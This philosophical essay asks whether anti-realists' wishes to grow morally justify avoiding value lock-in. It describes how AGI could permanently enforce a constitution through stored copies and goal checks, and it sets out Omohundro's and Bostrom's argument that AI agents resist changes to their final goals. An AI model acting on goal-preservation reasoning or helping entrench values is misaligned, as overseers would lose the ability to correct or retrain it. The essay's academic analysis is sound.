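# Do people's wishes to learn and grow give moral anti-realists a reason to avoid value lock-in?

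## Anti-realism, value lock-in and preferences about one's own values

Value lock-in is an event after which the people and institutions in power will, with high probability, only ever hold values from a much smaller set than before. Moral realists, who believe in moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, have a plain reason to avoid it, because today's values may be wrong and a society that has fixed them may never find out. Moral anti-realists, who do not believe in such truths, need a different reason, and some look for it in what people already want. People sometimes wish to learn, change their minds and become better than they are, and fixing today's values for good would frustrate those wishes. The argument belongs mostly to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. It has some practical urgency because advanced artificial intelligence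 (AI) could make lasting lock-in possible.

### What anti-realists deny

In *Mapping metaethics (with Lance Bush)* (2023), an introductory episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, moral psychology researcher Lance Bush explained the difference between moral realism and anti-realism. Moral realists think there are "stance-independent" moral facts, which don't depend on the values, standards or preferences of any real or hypothetical agent. If murder is wrong in this sense, it would still be wrong even if every person, group and holy book approved of it. Moral anti-realists think no moral truths hold independently of the attitudes of actual or idealized agents.

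Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, compares two facts about a diamond. It is made of carbon whatever people believe, but it is worth $1000 only because people think it is. Some anti-realists think that moral facts exist but depend on what people think, as the diamond's price does. Others deny that there are any moral facts. Among these, error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to describe the world but are never true, much as atheists view claims about God's love. Noncognitivists hold that moral claims are not meant to describe anything.

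Anti-realism does not imply that "anything goes". Bush points out that an anti-realist can think everyone should follow a certain rule, because whom a rule applies to is a separate question from what makes it true. The distinction between realism and anti-realism is also unclear. Utilitarians make rightness depend on happiness, which is a state of mind, yet philosophers often class them as realists. To distinguish the two, Joyce reports, Elizabeth Tropman proposes that a moral fact is objective unless someone's beliefs or feelings about the very thing in question are enough to settle it.

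### Being wrong by one's own lights

A person can be wrong about what to value even if there are no stance-independent truths about value. The families of anti-realism differ on what that mistake is.

According to simple subjectivism, whatever a person approves of is good for that person. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* illustrates the appeal of this idea by quoting a case from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. Ronnie has a reason to go to a party with dancing because he loves to dance, while Bradley has a reason to stay away because he hates it. Ronnie could be wrong about whether there will be dancing, or whether he loves dancing rather than the attention it brings him. If he is right about both, he has nothing else to get wrong. Joyce says that no professional philosopher holds the crudest version of this view, on which morality is like choosing an ice cream flavour, but it is a useful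 baseline.

According to idealizing subjectivism, what is valuable for a person can differ from what they want now. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* defines the view roughly as the claim that a thing is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would favour it after some idealizing process, such as learning all the relevant facts, imagining them vividly or getting rid of inconsistencies. The word "because" separates the view from realism. A realist can agree that a fully informed person would value the right things, since such a person would see that they are right, but an idealizing subjectivist thinks the informed person's attitudes make those things valuable. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Betty feels passionately about a cause but would reject her passion if she knew it came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice. On this view, she is wrong about the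 cause now. Carlsmith finds idealizing subjectivism attractive but doubts that it can supply an authoritative standard.

Constructivists hold that facts about what people have reason to do follow from the judgments people make. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains the best-known version, Sharon Street's, with two of her cases. In the first, a woman judges that she must get to Rome immediately but does not realise that she has to fly. She still has a reason to take a plane, because her judgment about Rome commits her to the necessary means. In the second, a woman judges that she should eat a bowl of chili and also that she should live a long and healthy life, but the chili contains nuts and she is allergic to them. Her judgment about health is tied to far more of what she cares about, so it outweighs the other, and she would be wrong to eat the chili.

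The same paper raises a problem for Street's constructivism. Suppose a diner judges that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup, and holds both judgments equally weakly. Neither judgment prevails, so constructivism seems to give her no reason to choose either dish. A person torn between liberty and equality could be in a similar position, with more at stake.

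Expressivists are noncognitivists who think that moral judgments express attitudes. A. J. Ayer held that calling it wrong to steal money is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. It is hard to see how anyone could be mistaken in doing that. Simon Blackburn's "quasi-realism" tries to show that expressivists can still talk about moral mistakes as people ordinarily do. His expressivist may say that stealing would be wrong even if everyone came to approve of it, since that sentence also expresses disapproval of stealing in a world where people approve of it. Similarly, a man who laughs at cruel jokes can suspect that his amusement is a fault. He is then disapproving of his own reaction, or expecting that he would lose it if he were more perceptive in ways he already admires.

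These accounts allow that people can be mistaken, but they do not rule out terrible values. Critics of constructivism often cite the example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who judges that he has reason to torture people for fun, and on Street's view he does have that reason. Carlsmith accepts that idealizing subjectivists face similar cases.

### What lock-in means

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) define a feature of the world as becoming locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. In global value lock-in, that feature is the values of powerful actors. Before lock-in, these actors might have ended up with many different values. Afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it.

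A value can include rules for its own revision, so a society could lock in a practice of debate as well as a creed. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could preserve, for example, democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, or an instruction always to do what some group of people would have wanted.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition available but still finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a condition that nobody can leave, whereas some of the most worrying cases involve rulers who could change their society at any time but never want to. Defining lock-in as a state that persists does not help much either. A society might be stuck in a cycle of booms and busts, changing constantly within a narrow range. Or the United States or China might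 come to dominate the world, and the winner's system of government might then change beyond recognition, yet which country won could still matter enormously. MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An event has this property if it could easily have gone another way and its effects both last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change how good the future is likely to be. Lock-in is then a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp boundary.

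### How AI could hold a constitution fixed

In the past, rulers died, their successors wanted other things, and officials bent the rules they were supposed to keep. MacAskill describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could remove these obstacles to value lock-in. He starts with a single dominant country, company or alliance that wants to preserve some constitution indefinitely.

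1. The dominant power trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives that AGI the means of enforcement, either by letting it govern or by building all police and military machines to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check whether the working systems have changed their goals while learning.

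MacAskill compares the last step to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two rival powers could do something similar by treaty if each could verify what the other's machines would obey.

The hard part is keeping the AI systems' goals stable while they go on learning. Finnveden and colleagues note that human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, so new experience can shift them, and that the values of AI systems may be similar. Their remedies include consulting freshly reset copies on important decisions, having copies that were briefed differently debate each other, and taking majority votes to cancel out random changes. An institution could also keep its systems away from any question that unsettled them and, at the extreme, put a stop to philosophy. They think an institution with uncontested military and economic power could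 last for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They argue that this is feasible but say little about whether anyone would do it. It would also require solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend, and they said in 2022 that nobody had yet done so.

The writer Wei Dai raised a good objection in the comments on a summary of the paper. Imagine a civilisation that has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument for a more efficient way to produce it, but the argument exploits a flaw in how every mind there reasons, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. Finnveden broadly agreed, and suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many people and AIs review it. A value can be misapplied even if it is stored perfectly, so even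 people who want to fix their values forever have some reason to keep thinking about what those values involve.

Lock-in could also happen gradually. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its position for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty more. Lock-in could happen within a single mind too, if people learn to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A zealot might make his faith immune to all future evidence, or give himself a wish to obey a certain teacher and a wish to keep that wish.

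### Preferences about preferences

The zealot's second wish is about his own desires. Philosophers distinguish such wishes from first-order values, the things a person values in the world, such as honesty, art or the welfare of animals. A meta-preference, or higher-order preference, is a preference about which preferences or values to have, or about how they should change. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't has a first-order desire and a meta-preference that opposes it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, give the example of people who notice racist or sexist instincts in themselves and want to be rid of them. They use a separate term, "preference-change preferences", for wishes about how preferences form. Someone might be glad to like vegetables but still object if an advertiser had used subliminal messages to cause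 this. Here, "meta-preference" covers both kinds.

A student might sign up for a philosophy course hoping that it will change her. She cannot name the values she hopes to end up with, but she wants to reach them by thinking. The smoker, by contrast, knows exactly which desire she wants to lose and would happily take a pill to get rid of it. The student's wish is a growth meta-preference, a wish that one's own values change through learning, experience or reflection. The zealot has a conserving meta-preference, because he wants some of his values to stay as they are, whatever he later comes to think. One person can easily have both kinds, about different values or even the same one. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference, so having such a wish does not settle how much it should count.

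### Learning facts, settling conflicts and acquiring values

The student might say that she wants to "learn what really matters". That phrase can describe three different processes, and an anti-realist has different reasons to care about each.

One is learning facts that help her act on values she already has. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot with no consciousness. When Alfred finds out, he stops caring about Doggo's happiness, but he still cares just as much about creatures that can feel. Lock-in need not prevent this kind of learning. An AI-run institution devoted to animal welfare could go on studying which animals feel pain for as long as it existed.

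Another is settling a conflict among values. Carlsmith's Giovanni thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases do not differ in any way that matters. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and no fact about children or suits determines which, though on reflection he would drop the third. People in Giovanni's position have a reason to think before they lock in their values, because those values are not yet consistent.

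The third process is the acquisition of new values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her may well call this brainwashing, even though after reading the book she would say it had shown her a more compelling way to live. Alfred's discovery helped him act on a concern he already had, whereas the novel would replace the altruist's concern for others.

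The distinction would be sharp for a machine with its goal written in one place, since anyone could check whether the goal had changed. People's goals are not written in one place, so the distinction is less clear for them. When Betty learns that she supports a cause in order to impress Beatrice, it is hard to say whether she then corrects a mistake, resolves a conflict or becomes a slightly different person. Of the eight cases Carlsmith uses to introduce idealizing subjectivism, only Alfred's is straightforwardly a matter of getting the facts right.

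### Why hold back?

Suppose the leader of a dominant state cares about honesty, art and animal welfare, and her engineers can build the system MacAskill describes. She can leave the system free to learn facts, and she has already settled the conflicts among her values as well as she cares to. If she does nothing, she and her successors may come to value other things. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill grants that declining to lock in one's values "might seem morally reckless", because it accepts the risk that a fascist regime will one day take over. A fascist could likewise object that declining to lock in fascist values accepts the risk that liberal democracy will take over.

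A realist can tell someone who could fix the future by her present values that those values may be false, and that a long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity debates its values in safety before doing anything irreversible, might show her where. An anti-realist cannot give this warning. An idealizing subjectivist can say that she may not know what a better-informed version of herself would value, but she can ask why that version should overrule her. An expressivist can say "you may be wrong", but those words express an attitude that she may not share. And if what is right depends on each person's attitudes at the time, then, as Joyce observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a change in moral views can be progress from the later point of view and decline from the earlier one, which is the one she has to decide from. If there is no moral truth to discover, why should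 she hold back?

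## The argument from wanting to grow, premise by premise

One answer is that the leader may not want her present values to rule the future regardless of what she would later think of them. The argument for this answer has four premises.

1. An anti-realist's reasons for acting come from the values she has.
2. Those values include growth meta-preferences, or wishes to grow.
3. Locking in her present values would frustrate those wishes.
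4. The wishes matter enough to her to outweigh what she would gain from lock-in.

An anti-realist who wants to grow therefore has a reason to keep further reflection possible. Uncertainty about moral truth is a different reason to delay lock-in, since it can motivate someone who has no wish to grow.

### What each premise needs

This argument draws on writers who mostly had other aims. Premise 1 is that anti-realists treat something like brute desire or preference as the source of people's reasons, which Carlsmith takes as familiar in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* If the leader asks why a better-informed version of herself should overrule her, idealizing subjectivists can use this premise to give a modest reply, that the better-informed version has as much say as she wants it to have.

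Premise 2 is a claim about a particular person's psychology, and anti-realism does not imply it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper about the goals of advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) allows that an agent might have final goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. Franklin and colleagues described similar wishes in people. We would need surveys to learn how many people have them. An anti-realist without such a wish can accept premise 1 and reject the conclusion.

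Premise 3 holds only if people want the future to follow the values they end up with, as well as wanting to change their values through reflection. Suppose the leader locks in her present values, spends her retirement reading philosophy, and comes to think that she cared too little about wild animals. Her wish to change her values through reflection has come true, even though the machines still enforce her old ones. Lock-in frustrates only the further wish that the future follow her new values. Premise 3 also depends on what is locked in, because a society could lock in a practice of debate without frustrating anyone's wish to go on thinking.

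Premise 4 compares the leader's wish to grow with the safety lock-in would give everything else she cares about. Her wish could be sincere and still too weak to outweigh that safety.

*The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay that closes a series defending moral anti-realism, argues for something close to this conclusion on different grounds. It recommends that many anti-realists defer to moral reflection, giving less weight to their present moral intuitions and more to what they would value if they were "perfectly wise and informed". Its reason is that people often understand their options poorly, not that they wish to change. It also addresses how individuals should reason about morality rather than what a dominant power should do with the future.

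### How much delay?

"Keep reflection open" could mean waiting ten years, waiting ten thousand, or never locking anything in.

A modest delay gives the leader time to learn more and to work through conflicts she already knows about. A fairly weak wish to grow could justify that if waiting had few downsides. In a long reflection lasting centuries, most of the changes would happen after her death and in other people's minds. To justify a delay that long, her wish would have to extend to those changes, including ones she cannot foresee.

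Permanent openness needs a wish that no amount of reflection satisfies, but reflection can satisfy many growth meta-preferences. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* points out that reflection is supposed to produce a result eventually, so a person who begins with an open mind has to become more conservative as she nears the end. She forms "convictions", which the essay defines as opinions that one protects against change. Someone who wanted only to arrive at well-considered values would then have nothing left to wait for. To stay open permanently, she would have to want to keep changing forever, or believe that no reflection could be thorough enough to act on irrevocably.

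### The case for preserving goals

A well-known argument about artificial agents points the other way. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) predicted that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Omohundro's reason is that almost any change to an agent's goals makes the future worse by the goals it has now. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation of that paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a random fault or a malicious arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would spend its future destroying what it now wants to protect.

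Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. The argument applies only to final goals, because an intelligent agent will drop a subgoal when it learns of a better means to its final goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess-playing robot that resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The leader seems to be in the robot's position. She cares about honesty, art and animal welfare, and if her successors care about something else, there will probably be less of all three.

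Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions, including some involving bargaining or threats, in which an agent gives up part of what it wants to save the rest. *Rational agents have universal drives* suggests that a system short of money might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with another case, in which an agent deters attacks by making itself value retaliation and letting its enemies see this.

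The relevant exception is an agent with preferences about its own goals. Omohundro treats it as a curiosity. His example is a machine whose utility is the total time for which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero, and he says that probably no one would want to design such a system. Bostrom, however, sees something similar in people. He observes that they often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. They also sometimes choose to change their values, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one and expects to love it.

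Another reason to hesitate before applying Omohundro's argument to people is that it assumes an agent with a consistent utility function, which people don't have. Omohundro expects intelligent machines to acquire one because inconsistency wastes resources. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel. Carlsmith used to like this line of thought and now likes it less. The traveller can stop circling by dropping any one of the three preferences, but each is something she really wants, and wanting to save fuel gives her no reason to drop one rather than another. Until she decides, she has no single set of goals to preserve. Someone with inconsistent preferences therefore has some reason to wait before locking in her values, but only until she has sorted them out.

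### Ann and Ben

A made-up example shows what a growth meta-preference adds. Ann and Ben can each lock in their present values today. Each thinks there is a 30% chance that further reflection would change those values if they don't lock them in. The 30% excludes learning new facts about how to get what they already want, because a locked-in system could still learn those. They score possible futures out of 10.

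| Which values govern the future | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Present values, which reflection would have left unchanged | 10 | 10 |
| Present values, which reflection would have changed | 10 | 2 |
| Changed values | 2 | 8 |

Ann cares only about whether her present values win. Lock-in gives her 10 for certain. Openness gives her a 70% chance of 10 and a 30% chance of 2:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

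She should lock in. Ben also wants his present values to win, but much less so if he would have abandoned them on reflection. For him lock-in is the gamble, because there is a 30% chance that he is fixing values he would have come to reject, and it is worth 7.6. Openness is worth more:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4

Ann and Ben both pick the option that best satisfies their current preferences, which is all that premise 1 requires. Ben is as unwilling as Omohundro's machines to sacrifice what he now wants, but lock-in is a poor way to get it. He doesn't want change for its own sake, since he would rather reflect and keep his values (10) than reflect and lose them (8).

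Ben's expected gain from openness is the chance that his values would change multiplied by how much better he thinks it is to live under the changed values than under the ones he would have rejected. That is 0.3 × (8 − 2) = 1.8, so openness is the better choice for him if its expected harm is less than 1.8. The harm might come from someone ruthless seizing power in the meantime. If he scores that disaster at 0, he could accept a risk of up to about 19% before lock-in became the better choice.

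The gain from waiting does not last forever. If Ben reflects for many years and comes to think there is only a 2% chance of any further change, waiting longer is worth 0.02 × 6, or 0.12, and a small risk would cancel that. His scores support a delay whose length depends on how the chance of change and the downsides of waiting shift over time, but they give little support to permanent openness.

These figures also depend on any change coming about in a way Ben accepts. He would not give an 8 to values he had picked up from the novel in Carlsmith's example, which turns its readers into egoists. Suppose the 30% chance of change is made up of a 20% chance that good reflection changes his values and a 10% chance that something corrupts values good reflection would have left alone. If he scores a future under corrupted values 2, openness is worth 8.8 and lock-in 8.4. His gain from openness falls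 from 1.8 to 0.4, although the total chance of change is the same.

*The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* offers a first-person reason to score futures as Ben does. Its author attributes past changes of mind to being open to logical arguments and to appeals that fitted deeply held intuitions, rather than to chance, and may expect more such changes. To such a person, a change of mind can be an insight rather than a failure to preserve goals.

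The essay concludes that no approach to reflection is best for everyone, and it does not conclude that Ann is making a mistake. It compares moral views to mountains seen through fog. If the fog clears and there are several mountains, someone who feels drawn to none of them loses nothing by looking for longer. But someone who has already found her mountain, knowing that others would choose differently, would give up something real by going back to having an open mind. An anti-realist can point out to Ann that she may not see the whole range of options, but if she has thought about that and still gives the same scores, the argument from wanting to grow gives her no further reason to change her mind.

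### A conflict, or a deeper value that never changes?

Someone could object that premise 2 misdescribes people. If the leader preferred other values, she would have them already, so her wish for different values shows only that two of her present values conflict. The smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes cares about her health and also enjoys smoking. Once she decides which matters more, she no longer wishes to change.

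An inner conflict plausibly explains the smoker's wish to change, but not the wish of the student who hopes that a philosophy course will change her. She cares how her values change, and would be horrified to get the same new values from a drug. She can want this without being in conflict, just as someone can ask a friend to choose her next novel without being torn between two books. Still, if every wish to grow were really an inner conflict, the argument would support at most a modest delay, because the leader could settle her conflicts and then lock in the result.

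A different objection accepts that the wish to grow is real but uses it to argue for lock-in. Perhaps a person's deepest values are, by definition, the ones she does not want to change. If Ben is willing to see his views on art or animals change, then those views were only provisional, and what he cares about most is that they change in the right way. By Omohundro's reasoning, he should protect that deeper value, his wish to grow, from modification.

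Much of this objection is right. Ben's way of scoring futures stays the same throughout the calculation, and he would be wise to protect it from anyone who wanted to turn him into Ann. But he might lock it in by instructing his machines to follow whatever values people reach by free discussion and to stop anyone from closing the discussion down. Society could then end up with any of a wide range of views about art or animals, which is the openness he wanted. The objection therefore changes what he should lock in, but most of the conclusion still holds.

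It counts more strongly against keeping everything open, including the rules of reflection. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes several choices about those rules that could affect the conclusions a person reaches. Years of thinking alone might make her lonely and distort her judgment, but companions would influence her too. The order in which she encounters the arguments could matter. So could enhancing her own mind, if she is not sure she would trust the person she became. If Ben fixes a procedure today, he fixes today's answers to all these questions, and he may want to improve those answers too.

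Ben could allow the procedure to be changed by a further procedure, but then the same question arises about that one. This regress can stop at the level where he no longer has any wishes about the rules. He probably has no opinion about how to revise the rules for revising the rules of reflection, and premise 1 gives him no reason to protect something he doesn't care about. Some constitutions allow their own amendment clauses to be amended, so a system of rules can work without a top level that nobody may change. But a bad amendment can then remove the protections too. Ben has to choose between making permanent a procedure that he might later think is flawed and leaving it open to people who might abuse it. His wish to grow gives him reasons for both.

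*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018) discusses a dilemma, adapted from Galen Strawson, that combines the two objections. If a new value follows rationally from values I already have, my new self was contained in my old one and I have created nothing. If the new value has no rational connection to my old ones, its arrival is not my doing. An opponent of openness could use this against premise 2, arguing that "growth" is either working out present values, which the leader could finish before locking them in, or a change that merely happens to her, which she has no reason to want.

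Callard replies that the dilemma places authority in the present self when it belongs to the future one. Someone trying to acquire a value, for example by struggling to keep up her interest in a new hobby or religion, looks up to the person she hopes to become and tries to understand her. Her present desires can cause the whole change, but whether they succeed depends on the values of a self who does not yet exist.

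This reply does not fit easily with premise 1, which takes a person's reasons from the values she has. An anti-realist can answer more simply that she can have a wish now without yet having the values it will lead to. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a prospective parent may already want to become someone who cares about another individual for that individual's own sake, or may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which bring the change of values with them. Either desire exists before the decision and can give a reason for it. Love for the particular child is a new value that comes later.

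### Is the wish too thin?

Even if the wish to grow is real and distinct from other values, it may not be important enough. Carlsmith raises a similar worry about why anti-realists should do moral philosophy. Philosophers compare their intuitions about particular cases with general principles and revise what doesn't fit. Realists can say that this brings them closer to the truth, but an anti-realist who meets an uncomfortable argument seems free to say "whatever" and carry on as before. One possible answer is that some people have a brute preference for consistent and systematic values, which Carlsmith compares to a hobby like stamp collecting.

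He has two complaints about that answer. First, if consistency is just one preference among many, people should weigh it against the others, but philosophers treat it as a strict requirement. He thinks they are right to, even if anti-realism is true. Someone who has decided both to buy a suit and not to buy it has no plan that anyone could carry out. Second, a preference about the structure of one's values doesn't seem compelling beside suffering, death, joy and oppression. If that is all anti-realists have to go on, he worries that ethics is "calling on something too dry and thin".

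The first complaint does not apply to the argument from wanting to grow, because that argument treats the wish as one consideration to weigh against others. Carlsmith did not aim the second complaint at wishes to grow either, but it applies to them with some force. If the leader keeps reflection open and her successors stop caring about animals, animals will suffer. It would be strange to accept that risk just because she likes the idea of her values developing.

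Ben's scores require a strong wish to grow. He gives only 2 to a future in which honesty, art and animals flourish exactly as he now hopes, only because he would have changed his mind. A mild wish to grow could not take eight points off such a future. A third person, Cara, might have scores halfway between Ann's and Ben's, giving 6 to a future under present values that she would have rejected and 5 to one under changed values. Lock-in is then worth 8.8 to her and openness 8.5. Cara has a substantial wish to grow but should still lock in her values, even before counting the risks of waiting.

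In a sequel, Carlsmith tries to give the anti-realist a fuller account. He accepts that every explanation of why someone cares about something must end in a brute motivation. For an anti-realist, this is as true of Ann's concern for her present values as of Ben's wish to revise his. But Carlsmith thinks he can say more about what the wish to revise one's values is for. He wants people to understand what they are doing with their one life and to choose it, instead of carrying on with habits that someone or something else gave them.

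In Carlsmith's main example, you are eating pork when a friend tells you about a man who keeps a dog for months in a metal crate too small for it to roll over in, beats it, and plans to eat it. You are horrified, but then you remember that farms keep pigs in similar conditions, and find that you don't much mind. After some thought, you realise that your sympathy follows your own culture's ideas about which animals matter, and that in a culture that brutalised dogs you would probably have gone along with it. You could stop there, or you could do what he calls "looking again" and ask what horrified you about the dog's situation and whether the pig's situation has it too.

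Someone who wants to look again is worried mainly about the pig, or whatever else she may be failing to see, rather than the structure of her values. This kind of wish to grow matters because of her first-order values, so a leader who has it can weigh it against the suffering that lock-in might prevent without treating a trivial interest as comparable to a catastrophe. If she had fixed her values before that dinner, she might have protected dogs forever but left pigs in crates.

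The reply works best for someone who already cares about suffering wherever it occurs and has overlooked some of it. She needs to learn more about pigs, and a system with her values locked in could learn that for her. The harder case is a leader who cares only about the animals her culture favours. Looking again at pigs would give her a new concern, and nothing in her present attitude to them gives her a reason to want it. Carlsmith thinks she is partly free to decide, because what people value depends partly on what they choose. If she puts down the pork because of the pig's suffering, it will turn out that she cared about that suffering, but she is equally free to finish her meal.

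Carlsmith admits that his account leaves open how much the examined life is worth. It competes with other activities, such as jogging and practising public speaking, and he can say only that it is worth a lot to him. Ben could say the same about his wish to grow. Ben's position would be stronger if wishes about one's own desires had special authority over those desires, an idea that many philosophers have drawn from Harry Frankfurt's account of the will.

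## Whether higher-order desires have special authority

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt argued that people differ from other creatures with desires because they care which of their desires move them to act. If this makes some desires more truly a person's own than others, Ben could say that his wish to grow outranks his concern for art and animals, however strong that concern is. Even Cara, whose wish to grow was too weak to make openness her better choice, might then have to avoid locking in her values.

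### Three addicts

Frankfurt defines a second-order desire as a desire to have or lack some desire. For example, a doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving so that he understands them better, without wanting to take the drug. Frankfurt is more interested in second-order volitions. Someone has a second-order volition when he wants a particular desire, such as his desire to concentrate on his work, to be the one that moves him to act.

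Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always loses his fight against it. He wants to take the drug, he wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. By taking that side he makes it "more truly his own", so he can sensibly say that the craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, and may reason well about how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt thinks animals and young children are wantons too. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and would try to revive his craving if it faded.

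The willing addict is a problem for anyone who hopes this account will favour growth, because his wish to keep his craving is a conserving meta-preference. If higher-order desires have authority simply because they are higher-order, his wish has as much authority as the student's wish that a philosophy course will change her. Frankfurt also notes that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and that they express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

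The account also fits the student less well than it fits the smoker who wants to stop craving cigarettes. Wanting a desire to move you normally implies that you already have it, but the student cannot name the values she hopes to acquire. The closest case in the 1971 paper is a footnote about someone who admires another man so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that man, without knowing what that is. Frankfurt sets this case aside as non-standard, but many growth meta-preferences resemble it.

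### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why a person could not be a wanton about her second-order desires, indifferent to which of them prevails. Second-order desires are "simply desires", he wrote, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. Suppose Ben has two second-order desires: he wants to revise his values, and he also wishes he were more loyal to the convictions he has. A third-order desire could back one of them, but we could then ask why that desire has any special authority, and so on without end.

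Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He said that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question remains. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate his later thinking with the example of checking a sum. A person could recheck her arithmetic forever, but at some point she decides that she has checked enough, and she can decide this without proving that another check would find no error.

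Watson thought that this either stops the regress arbitrarily or shows that commitment matters rather than the order of a desire. People can commit themselves directly to a course of action without any second-order desire. If Ben's wish to grow has authority because he is committed to it, then the wish of the dominant state's leader to protect animals can have the same authority, since she can commit herself to it just as decisively.

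Watson distinguishes instead between what a person wants and what she values. Her values are roughly the aims and principles that, in a calm and honest moment, she would say make up a good and defensible life. A man brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may still be averse to it after he stops seeing any justification for staying married. His aversion is a desire but not one of his values. Watson adds that people deciding what to do usually ask which action is most worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to be moved by. Once they judge that an action is worth doing, they also want the desire to do it to prevail, and this second-order volition gets its authority from that judgment.

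On this view, the leader's wish to grow has authority if she thinks growing is a worthwhile part of life. That is a better basis for authority than an isolated second-order desire, but it puts growth on the same level as honesty, art and animal welfare.

### Wholeheartedness, policies and desiring to desire

In his later work Frankfurt relied less on levels of desire and came to think that a person ends a conflict between her desires by becoming wholehearted, which means being fully resolved about which side she is on. She then needs no higher-level desire, because there is no conflict left to settle. But Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, questions how far this account solves the regress problem, and Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that it fails because it still rests on a person's attitudes towards her own desires.

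Even if wholeheartedness stops the regress, it does not favour growth over other values. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, calls the unity it brings "purely structural", since a person can have it whatever she desires. A zealot, for example, can be wholehearted about his faith. If the leader is torn between growth and the safety of animals, then on Frankfurt's account she has not yet made up her mind, but the account does not settle which she should choose.

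The same lectures contain a stronger claim that might seem to help Ben. Frankfurt argues that a desire by itself gives a person no reason to satisfy it, only the problem of whether to accept it. Many philosophers think instead that every desire gives at least a weak reason. Frankfurt imagines a loving father who suddenly feels a desire to kill his son and is horrified by it. In Frankfurt's view, the father has no reason to shoot, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh, because he does not accept the desire as his own.

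If Frankfurt is right, people can remove the authority of some of their desires by disowning them. But the leader identifies with her desires for honesty, art and animal welfare, so her wish to grow cannot remove their authority in this way.

Frankfurt's account of caring may even favour lock-in. On his account, someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it, at least until she has achieved her goal, and would try to refresh the desire if it began to fade, whereas someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb would not mind if that desire vanished. If Frankfurt is right, the leader's concern for animals already includes a higher-order desire to keep that concern, though she might want to keep it only so long as she did not find that animals felt nothing. But if higher-order support gave desires special authority, much of that authority would go to values she already has.

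Michael Bratman accepts Watson's point that a hierarchy of mere desires has no special authority. Bratman (2000), in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, emphasises that adults also make plans and policies, reflect on their motives, and see themselves as carrying out projects over time. Some of their policies are about their own motives, as when a man with a bad temper has a policy of giving no weight to his wish for revenge. According to *Structures of Agency*, a review of Bratman's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, such "self-governing policies" settle what a person really wants because intentions and policies help organise her life over time.

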